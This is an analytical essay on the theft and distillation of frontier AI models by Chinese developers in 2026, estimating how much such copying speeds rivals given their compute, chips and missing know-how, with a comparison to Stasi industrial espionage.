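Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and doesn't need to train a student model. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, distinguished this from distillation. She said distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of making its own.

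If the thief did want to train a student model, it would have the stolen model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, and the owner could not cut off its access. This last advantage has grown. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. These defences would not affect a copy running on the thief's own chips.

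The thief could also take a model that was never on sale. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Safeguards can also make distilling a released model less effective in the areas they cover. Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

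### The campaigns of 2026

OpenAI was the first to complain. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. In the letter, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting reasoning and were combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences.

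Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report raised the count again:

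| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
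| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |

The four companies at the bottom of the table held about 190 million exchanges between May and July, roughly 12 times the total Anthropic had disclosed in February. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the period the June letter covers and 1.6 million a day from May to July, so either the campaign grew after the letter or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it. These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and argues that the campaigns justify American export controls on chips.

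On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found more than 15,000 users trying to draw out its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI believed a core group had ties to Moonshot but wasn't sure all the users were connected. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so most of the campaign's material came too late to help K3.

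### The American government's response

On 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign actors accountable, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the issue with other governments (TechRadar, *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*). A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026).

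On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it ran them. The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them.

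The dates in the advisory weaken its strongest claim. According to SecureWorld, the agencies link DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to a list of American models that includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of those four came out, so their answers can only have gone into later versions. The original R1 could have drawn on older OpenAI models, but that is a much shorter list. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and K3 came out in mid-July, so Fable 5 can have contributed to only the last weeks of K3's training.

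### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The three that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer the state-run Global Times in June.

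Chinese officials have replied in their place. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the charges (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

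The ministry is right that the technique is common. On 24 July the head of Nvidia published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. Caixin Global reports that Meta released an open-weight model in August and openly described the distillation in its training. But using a common technique can still break a contract, and Toner told the Senate that all three leading American companies judged that the campaigns had violated their terms of service.

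### How much it sped them up

Anthropic's February disclosure attributes the Chinese companies' progress "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models. Toner saw strong evidence that the companies distil American models. She thought this clearly helped them, but could not tell from public information how much. She considered distillation unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so closely, and thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other forms of theft.

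Epoch AI tried to estimate how much training on a stronger model's output helps a rival, as part of asking whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The smaller company could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' output. Epoch AI saw no reason to expect it to invent faster, because experiments take compute and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. It thought that copying methods helps both sides, since the leaders also read their rivals' papers. It considered training on the leaders' model output the most promising route, and guessed that this cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

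The evidence behind that guess is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In the experiment with R1, distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH, a difference so large that it suggests neither result is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained, so the saving from distillation was at most sixfold. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the gap is wider on some tests.

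The amount of data probably doesn't limit distillers. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. At the same rate, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 trillion, and even at 1,000 tokens per exchange it would have 150 billion. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not publish the number of exchanges or the size of the uplift.

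A saving in compute can be turned into time. On the trend that RAND's study of algorithmic secrets cites, better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. If growth in computing power contributes as much progress again, the two together are worth a halving every four months, and a saving by a factor of k is worth

J = 4 × log₂ k months

A threefold saving equals about six months of progress, and a fivefold saving about nine. If the leaders' progress has since doubled in speed, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, the same savings equal three to five months. So distillation may bring a follower three to nine months closer to the leader. The best Chinese models are 6 to 9 months behind the best released American ones, and on this estimate they would be roughly 9 to 18 months behind without distillation.

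The companies' behaviour suggests that they value this kind of copying highly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The finished models also show traces of copying. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* reports a study in which Kimi K3's reasoning and final answer both shifted towards Claude's style when researchers gave it just 1% of a passage of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. Some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to draw from K3 than from the next closest model. This is good evidence that K3 learned from such text, but it doesn't show how much worse K3 would have been without it.

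Other evidence points to the companies' own research. MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace the experiments. DeepSeek invented a way to cut the memory a model needs while running and a cheaper method of training by trial and error. K3 runs very efficiently on data-centre chips because of Moonshot's engineering, which can't be copied from a model's answers. Followers have also caught up quickly without distillation. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

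The gap between Chinese and American models has averaged about seven months since 2023, even as the distillation campaigns grew, and the best open-weight models slipped slightly further behind in early 2026. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap should have shrunk. Growing differences in compute may have hidden part of the benefit, but Epoch AI doubts that the overall compute gap has changed much. The evidence therefore supports Toner's view better than the agencies', and the low end of the three-to-nine-month range is more likely than the high end. If Chinese companies depended on Claude, the models they train from now on should fall behind because of Anthropic's October defences. That effect will be hard to isolate, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time.

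Some of the traffic was for research and engineering rather than distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design, and SenseTime used it to write distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Both companies were using a leading model for research work, as a thief would. Nobody has published figures for how much faster the work went, but these cases confirm that a rival's best alternative to theft can include American models whose owners never meant the rival to have them.

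That alternative is B in the formula for the marginal gain, so theft is less valuable to a rival that can distil the model successfully. Good defences against distillation therefore make theft more valuable. On the rough figures given earlier, if those defences pushed a rival from about six months behind the owner's best internal model to about a year behind, the rival would gain a factor of 2 from stealing that model, rather than 1.5.

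### Approaching a leader and passing it

A distiller stays behind for reasons that can be added up. Let h be the months the owner keeps a new model in-house before selling it, c the months the rival needs to collect answers and train on them, and s the shortfall of the student, measured in months of progress. The rival's lag behind the owner's best model is then

lag = h + c + s

If h is 4, c is 3 and s is 4, the rival is 7 months behind what the owner sells and 11 months behind what the owner has. Distilling every new release lets the rival keep pace with the owner but not catch up. Even a perfect student would be h + c months behind what the owner has, and h grows if the owner sells its best models only to chosen customers.

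A student model can beat its teacher at some tasks. DeepSeek, for example, drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and a student that learned the best of each might do better overall than any one of them. A developer can also continue with its own trial-and-error training after copying. These gains come from selection, checking and new research, which copying only makes easier. Epoch AI therefore considers catching up useful to a company that hopes to overtake the leader, since a rival close behind needs only one good idea that the leader lacks.

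The same ceiling applies to stolen weights, because a copy is no better than the original. Stealing the newest internal model cuts h, c and s almost to zero on the day the thief gets it running, but the stolen model doesn't improve afterwards. If the thief only used it, the lag would grow back to 11 months over the next 11 months. A distiller gains less, but can renew that gain with each release.

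To pass the owner, a thief or a distiller has to do its own research faster than the owner does, and the thief starts well ahead of the distiller. A distiller that is 11 months behind and wants to catch up in two years must make 35 months of progress while the owner makes 24, which is 1.46 times the owner's pace. A thief that starts level with the owner needs to be only slightly faster, though the owner has the same model and usually more chips to run it on.

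## The computing power a stolen model needs

A stolen model does no research until it is running on chips. Research then needs chips twice, to run the AI workers and to test the ideas they come up with. A rival with fewer chips than the owner might therefore gain much less from the same file. In steps, the argument is:

1. A stolen model adds research labour in proportion to how many copies of it the thief can run.
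2. The thief has fewer chips than the owner, so it runs fewer copies.
3. Somebody still has to test the copies' ideas, and the thief has fewer chips for that too.
4. So the model speeds up the thief's research less than the owner's.

A Chinese thief would certainly have fewer chips, but it is less clear how much this would reduce the gain from the stolen model. A shortage of chips for experiments slows the thief with or without the model, so "half the pace" in AI 2027 didn't mean half the gain. The shortage reduces the gain only if extra labour is a poor substitute for the missing experiments.

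### A thief with a fifth of the chips

Let a company's research speed be

speed = labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

with a = 0.5, close to the 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule. Two companies have equal human staffs, which count as 1 unit of labour each, and equal experiment compute, which also counts as 1. The leader's AI adds 9 units of labour, so its research runs at √10, or about 3.2 times its old speed. A rival steals the same model but has only a fifth of the leader's inference compute. Its copies add 1.8 units, and its speed rises to √2.8, or about 1.7.

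The rival gets a fifth of the AI labour but nearly a third of the speedup, because the first copies help more than later ones. The theft itself adds less than this speedup, since the rival would otherwise have run another model on the same chips. If that model did a third as much work per chip, it would add 0.6 units of labour and bring the rival's speed to √1.6, or 1.26. The theft would then make the rival 1.67 / 1.26 = 1.32 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the rival had as many chips as the leader, that figure would be √10 / √4 = 1.58.

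If the rival also has only a fifth of the experiment compute, all its speeds fall to 45% of what they were. Its research speed is then 0.45 without AI and 0.75 with the stolen model, which is still slower than the leader was before it had any AI. But the theft makes its research 1.7 times as fast, the same speedup as before.

The assumption of equal staffs affects this result. If the rival also had a fifth of the leader's researchers, its labour would rise tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0, and it would get the leader's full speedup of 3.2. The reduction in speedup depends on how many chips the rival has per researcher, so a small company could gain as much in proportion as a large one.

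### When experiments are hard to replace

In the formula above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. With equal weights on labour L and experiment compute K, the general formula is

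speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

An elasticity of 1 gives the earlier formula. At 0.5 the two inputs are poor substitutes and the formula becomes

speed = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

From a starting point of 1 each, unlimited labour makes 1/L vanish and the speed reaches 2. Nothing can take it higher except more experiment compute. The table shows how many times as fast each company's research becomes with the model, at different elasticities:

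| Elasticity | Leader | Rival with a fifth of the inference compute | Rival with a fifth of both kinds | Limit for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

As the elasticity falls, a shortage of chips for running copies matters less, because even the leader can't make much use of extra copies, while a shortage of chips for experiments becomes decisive. At an elasticity of 0.5, a model that makes the leader's research 82% faster makes a rival's research only 12% faster if the rival has a fifth of the leader's compute of each kind.

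METR's findings at Anthropic imply a progress multiplier of about 2.6. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity as low as 0.5, which would limit the multiplier to 2. But Anthropic's computing power has also been growing, which allows more experiments and raises the limit, so the conflict is smaller than it looks.

### Estimates from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted the equation

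ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years. If the companies raised their compute per employee by more than the change in relative price, σ is above 1 and compute can readily stand in for researchers. The estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result from the same data when they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its best model. If a company's compute grows tenfold, but so does the compute needed to train its best model, it can run no more of these experiments than before. These full-scale experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies had spent a larger share of their money on them, as they would for something they couldn't replace. This time Whitfill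 and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-scale experiments therefore comes out the same every year, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. An error of the same factor throughout wouldn't affect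 σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The first estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and below 1, to 0.89, with a different way of pricing compute. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every variant.

Which count is better depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. If a researcher can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and trust the result, raw compute is the right measure. But small tests understate the value of some ideas. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute in larger training runs. The true elasticity probably lies between the two estimates. Greenblatt's rule, which implies an elasticity of 1, is a reasonable middle value but has little evidence behind it.

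Later work on the economics of AI research leaves open whether compute would limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which could be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but it models only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

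The elasticity σ also determines whether a thief could overcome a shortage of chips by improving its algorithms. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of the model on the same chips, and those copies find better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, this loop could in principle keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the supply of experiments limits the loop, unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this exception implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the same acceleration.

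### Ability that comes from running the model

Some of a model's ability comes from the computing it does while it works, called inference compute. A model may reason for an hour before it answers, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best, and whoever runs it must supply the computing power each time. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that securing the weights of closed models would become less important if developers rapidly increased the inference compute that deployed models use. A thief would get what the model learned in training but would have to supply the inference compute from its own chips. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to states and argues that even after a theft, the country with more chips and electricity to run the model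 might outcompete the other.

If every AI worker in the worked example needed ten times as much computing power, the leader's AI would add only 0.9 units of labour, bringing its research speed to √1.9, or 1.38. The rival's copies would add 0.18 units, bringing its speed to √1.18, or 1.09. The stolen model would then make the rival's research 9% faster than it would be with no AI, instead of 67% faster. The leader would lose most of its speedup too, but the rival's speedup would fall from 31% to 23% of the leader's.

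Ord's conclusion holds only if the extra inference compute goes into deployment. Developers can also use it during training, by having a model reason at length about a problem and then training it on the attempts that worked. The resulting improvement is in the weights, so a thief gets it without repeating that computation. Both uses have grown together, so Ord's argument applies to only part of a modern model's ability. The October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) softened "lower" to "somewhat lower".

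### How many chips China has

Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This shows roughly how much the stocks differ, though peak speed isn't the same as useful work.

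| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1.2 million |
| All of China, spring 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 million |
| China including rented foreign chips, 2026 | 4.6 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, autumn 2026 | 81,000 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are Epoch AI's median estimates. ChinaTalk estimated its range from both supply and demand, according to its article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The larger Chinese total comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ServerNews reports that this total includes about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese users access through foreign cloud companies, and that the institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. A state might hesitate to put stolen weights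 on servers that a foreign company controls, so the smaller total is the safer estimate of what a thief could use.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training as China.

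Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite pictures to calculate how much heat, and so how much electricity, the buildings could handle. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the resulting chip count at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

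Chips, not electricity, limit the site's computing power. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power, so a Chinese data centre with as much electricity as an American one would have 40% of its compute. Huawei also can't make enough chips, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip.

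### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

Any AI chip can do a model's arithmetic, but running a large model quickly takes a lot of software written for that chip. Small programs called kernels each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as the hardware allows. Other software divides the model among dozens of chips and passes results between them. Most developers have tuned all this software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

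DeepSeek, with Huawei's help, has done this work more publicly than anyone else. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* says that for Huawei's newest chip, DeepSeek had to rebuild the kernels for matrix multiplication, for picking out the largest values and for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), along with the code that lets chips exchange results. DeepSeek also adopted a compiler, TileLang, so that programmers could write a kernel once and run it on different makers' chips. But ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reported in October that two features which guarantee identical results on repeated runs worked only on Nvidia's chips.

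TecnoAndroid reports that the effort raised the output of each Ascend 950DT chip running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code and live figures comparing the chip with an unnamed competitor. The industry takes the competitor to be Nvidia's Blackwell, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Competitor |
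|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for one user | 138 | 239 |
| Prompt tokens read per second, per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Income per chip per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

The Huawei chip comes closest to Blackwell when generating text, which depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver the weights. Its memory is half as fast as Blackwell's. It has only about 17% of Blackwell's raw 8-bit arithmetic speed, so it falls further behind when reading prompts. That weakness would matter less for AI research workers because they repeatedly read the same files, and the system can reuse results from input it has already processed. In DeepSeek's live traffic, 97% of the input had already been processed.

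These figures give a rough idea of how many copies a thief could run. A chip that writes 6,800 tokens a second in total, at 212 a second for each user, serves about 32 users at once. If a stolen frontier model took 20 times as much work per token as V4.1 Flash, each chip could run 1.6 copies, and 10,000 chips could run 16,000. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports plans for a site with 16 times as many chips. A large Chinese developer could therefore run thousands of copies of a stolen model, though fewer than the owner could.

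A thief probably wouldn't match DeepSeek's results, though. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain that DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly around Huawei's chips, and later changed V4.1 Flash to spread across 64 of them at a time. A stolen American model would be designed for its owner's hardware. If it relied on 4-bit arithmetic, for example, the thief would be running it on a Huawei chip that does 2 quadrillion such operations a second, compared with up to 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. The thief could distil the stolen model into one designed for Huawei's chips, but that would take time and the new model would lose some ability.

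Testing ideas is harder on these chips than running workers, because many experiments are small training runs and training depends heavily on arithmetic. According to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*, a Deutsche Bank analyst who studied DeepSeek's figures concluded that large-scale pre-training in China still relies on leading foreign chips. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. If the analyst is right, Huawei's progress has eased the shortage of chips for running workers, which matters most when labour and experiments are good substitutes. It has done less to ease the shortage of chips for experiments, which matters when they are not.

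### Can a thief get round the shortage?

Models become cheaper to run, as DeepSeek's software shows. If running costs in the worked example fell to a fifth, the rival's stolen copies would add 9 units of labour and its research would run 3.2 times as fast. Its marginal gain over the weaker model would rise from 1.32 to 1.58. But the leader's costs would fall too, and its speed would rise to √46, or 6.8. Cheaper inference therefore makes theft more valuable but doesn't help the thief catch up. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to pull further ahead even if the ratio of chips stays fixed, because they can set more of the best AIs to work on their own research. In April it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

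Better judgement about which experiments to run would help a thief more. The main reason Whitfill and Wu give for thinking labour can replace compute is that researchers with more time can design tests more carefully, drop weak ideas early and learn more from small runs. The rival with a fifth of both kinds of compute and an elasticity of 0.5 gained only 12%. If the stolen model also let it learn twice as much from each experiment, its research would become 2.1 times as fast. No other change to the example makes so large a difference. But Kirgis and colleagues found that current models are weak at this kind of judgement. A model worth stealing for its judgement would have to be considerably better, and its owner would benefit from that judgement too.

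AI can already write software for Huawei's chips. *AscendGYM* (2026) is a set of tasks in which an agent receives a working kernel and must make it faster without breaking it. According to Clark, in *Import AI 482*, Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by GPT-5.6 and then the open-weight GLM-5.3. Clark expects such tools to help Chinese developers get more from their own chips and so to weaken export controls. These results support AI 2027's assumption that a stolen model could help with its own installation, but they cover only the first 17 tasks, which concern memory access in basic kernels. Coordinating thousands of chips is a different kind of problem. A Chinese company can also download GLM-5.3 or rent Opus 5, so a stolen model would help only to the extent that it outperforms them. Since DeepSeek has released its code, the next company to move a model to Huawei's chips starts with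 much of the work done, as Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* points out.

A government could also gather chips from many companies into one programme. In the AI 2027 scenario, China puts 40% of its computing power behind a single developer. That share of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 1.1 million, about as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The chips wouldn't all have to be in one place. DeepSeek gives 128 chips as the smallest group that can run its model efficiently, so copies of a stolen model could run at dozens of sites. Small experiments could be spread out too, since only large training runs need a single enormous cluster.

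The obstacles to pooling chips are commercial and political. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would concentrate their chips more than any American company does, because they compete so fiercely. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* calculated that Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, and that a single system containing all of them would match OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas as planned for summer 2026. The commenter thought Huawei was much more likely to sell the chips piecemeal. Chips used for research also earn nothing from customers. At DeepSeek's December rate, 10,000 fully used Ascend chips bring in about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) a year, which a state could forgo far more easily than a company could.

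Pooling would change the value of a theft considerably. On the rough figures for late 2026, Anthropic's newest internal model gives it a progress multiplier of 2.6, and the rival's best alternative would give 1.7 if the rival had Anthropic's chips. By Greenblatt's rule, the two models add about 4.7 and 1.6 units of labour to a human staff of 1. Scaling both down to the rival's inference compute per researcher gives these marginal gains:

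| Inference compute per researcher, as a share of Anthropic's | Marginal gain |
|---|---|
| All | 1.53 |
| Two-fifths | 1.36 |
| A fifth | 1.23 |
| A tenth | 1.14 |

MiniMax and Zhipu, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, would be near the bottom of the table unless their research staffs are also much smaller. A national programme with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would have been near the top a year ago. If Anthropic has tripled its compute since then, the same programme would now have about a third as much compute as Anthropic. With a staff as large as Anthropic's, it would gain about 30%, or somewhat more if it gave up some experiments to run extra copies of the model.

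## Know-how that does not come with the weights

A company that develops a frontier model also builds a great deal around it. Its engineers write the software through which the model edits files and starts experiments. They may train the model on the company's own code, and its researchers spend months finding out which jobs they can hand over. A thief who takes only the weights gets little of this. That gives a third reason, after the rival's existing models and its shortage of chips, to think that estimates of the gain from theft are too high:

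1. A model speeds up its owner's research partly because of what surrounds it: serving software, agent tools, familiar code, training environments and staff who are used to managing it.
2. A thief lacks some of these.
3. Replacing them takes time, and the replacements may be worse.
4. So the same model helps the thief less than it helps its owner, and later.

Missing know-how would lower f, the share of the owner's speedup that the thief gets, in the formula m = (1 + f × (A − 1)) / B. On the rough figures for late 2026, the owner's speedup (A) is 2.6 and the speedup from the thief's best alternative (B) is 1.7. A thief that got the full benefit (f = 1) would then do research 1.53 times as fast as with that alternative. If f is 0.8, that falls to 1.34, and if f is 0.6, to 1.15. At about 0.44 the gain disappears, because the thief would do as well with the model it already has, which works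 with the thief's tools.

Getting the model to work later can reduce the benefit of the theft just as much. In the earlier example, a stolen model starts out 50% better for research than the alternative, which catches up at a steady percentage rate over six months. In that time the thief does 9 months' worth of research instead of 7.4, so the theft adds 1.6 months' worth. If the thief spends the first two months getting the model to work, the theft adds only 0.7 months' worth, because the model's advantage is largest in those months.

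Nobody has measured f for a stolen AI model. But states have stolen technology for centuries, and economists and historians have tried to work out how much the thefts helped.

### East Germany's spies

The best measurements come from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. It holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used keywords to assign most of the items to 16 industries, then checked whether the industries that received more information caught up with West Germany faster. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated

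change in productivity gap over the next three years = β × (items received in the past three years / output) + other factors

where the other factors include each country's patenting and how far behind the industry already was. β came out negative, so the gap narrowed more where more information had arrived.

The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made a second estimate using only informants who were already active in 1970, and found a somewhat larger effect. They also looked at 18 other developed countries, which didn't receive the Stasi's information, and found no general link between its spying and their productivity.

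In the version they published three years later under the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity as a fraction of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Equivalently, spying kept East Germany's relative productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been (American Economic Association, *Stealing trade secrets*, 2020). According to the working paper, West German productivity was about 2.9 times East Germany's in 1989, so by these estimates spying raised East Germany from about 30% of the West German level to 35%. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half as large.

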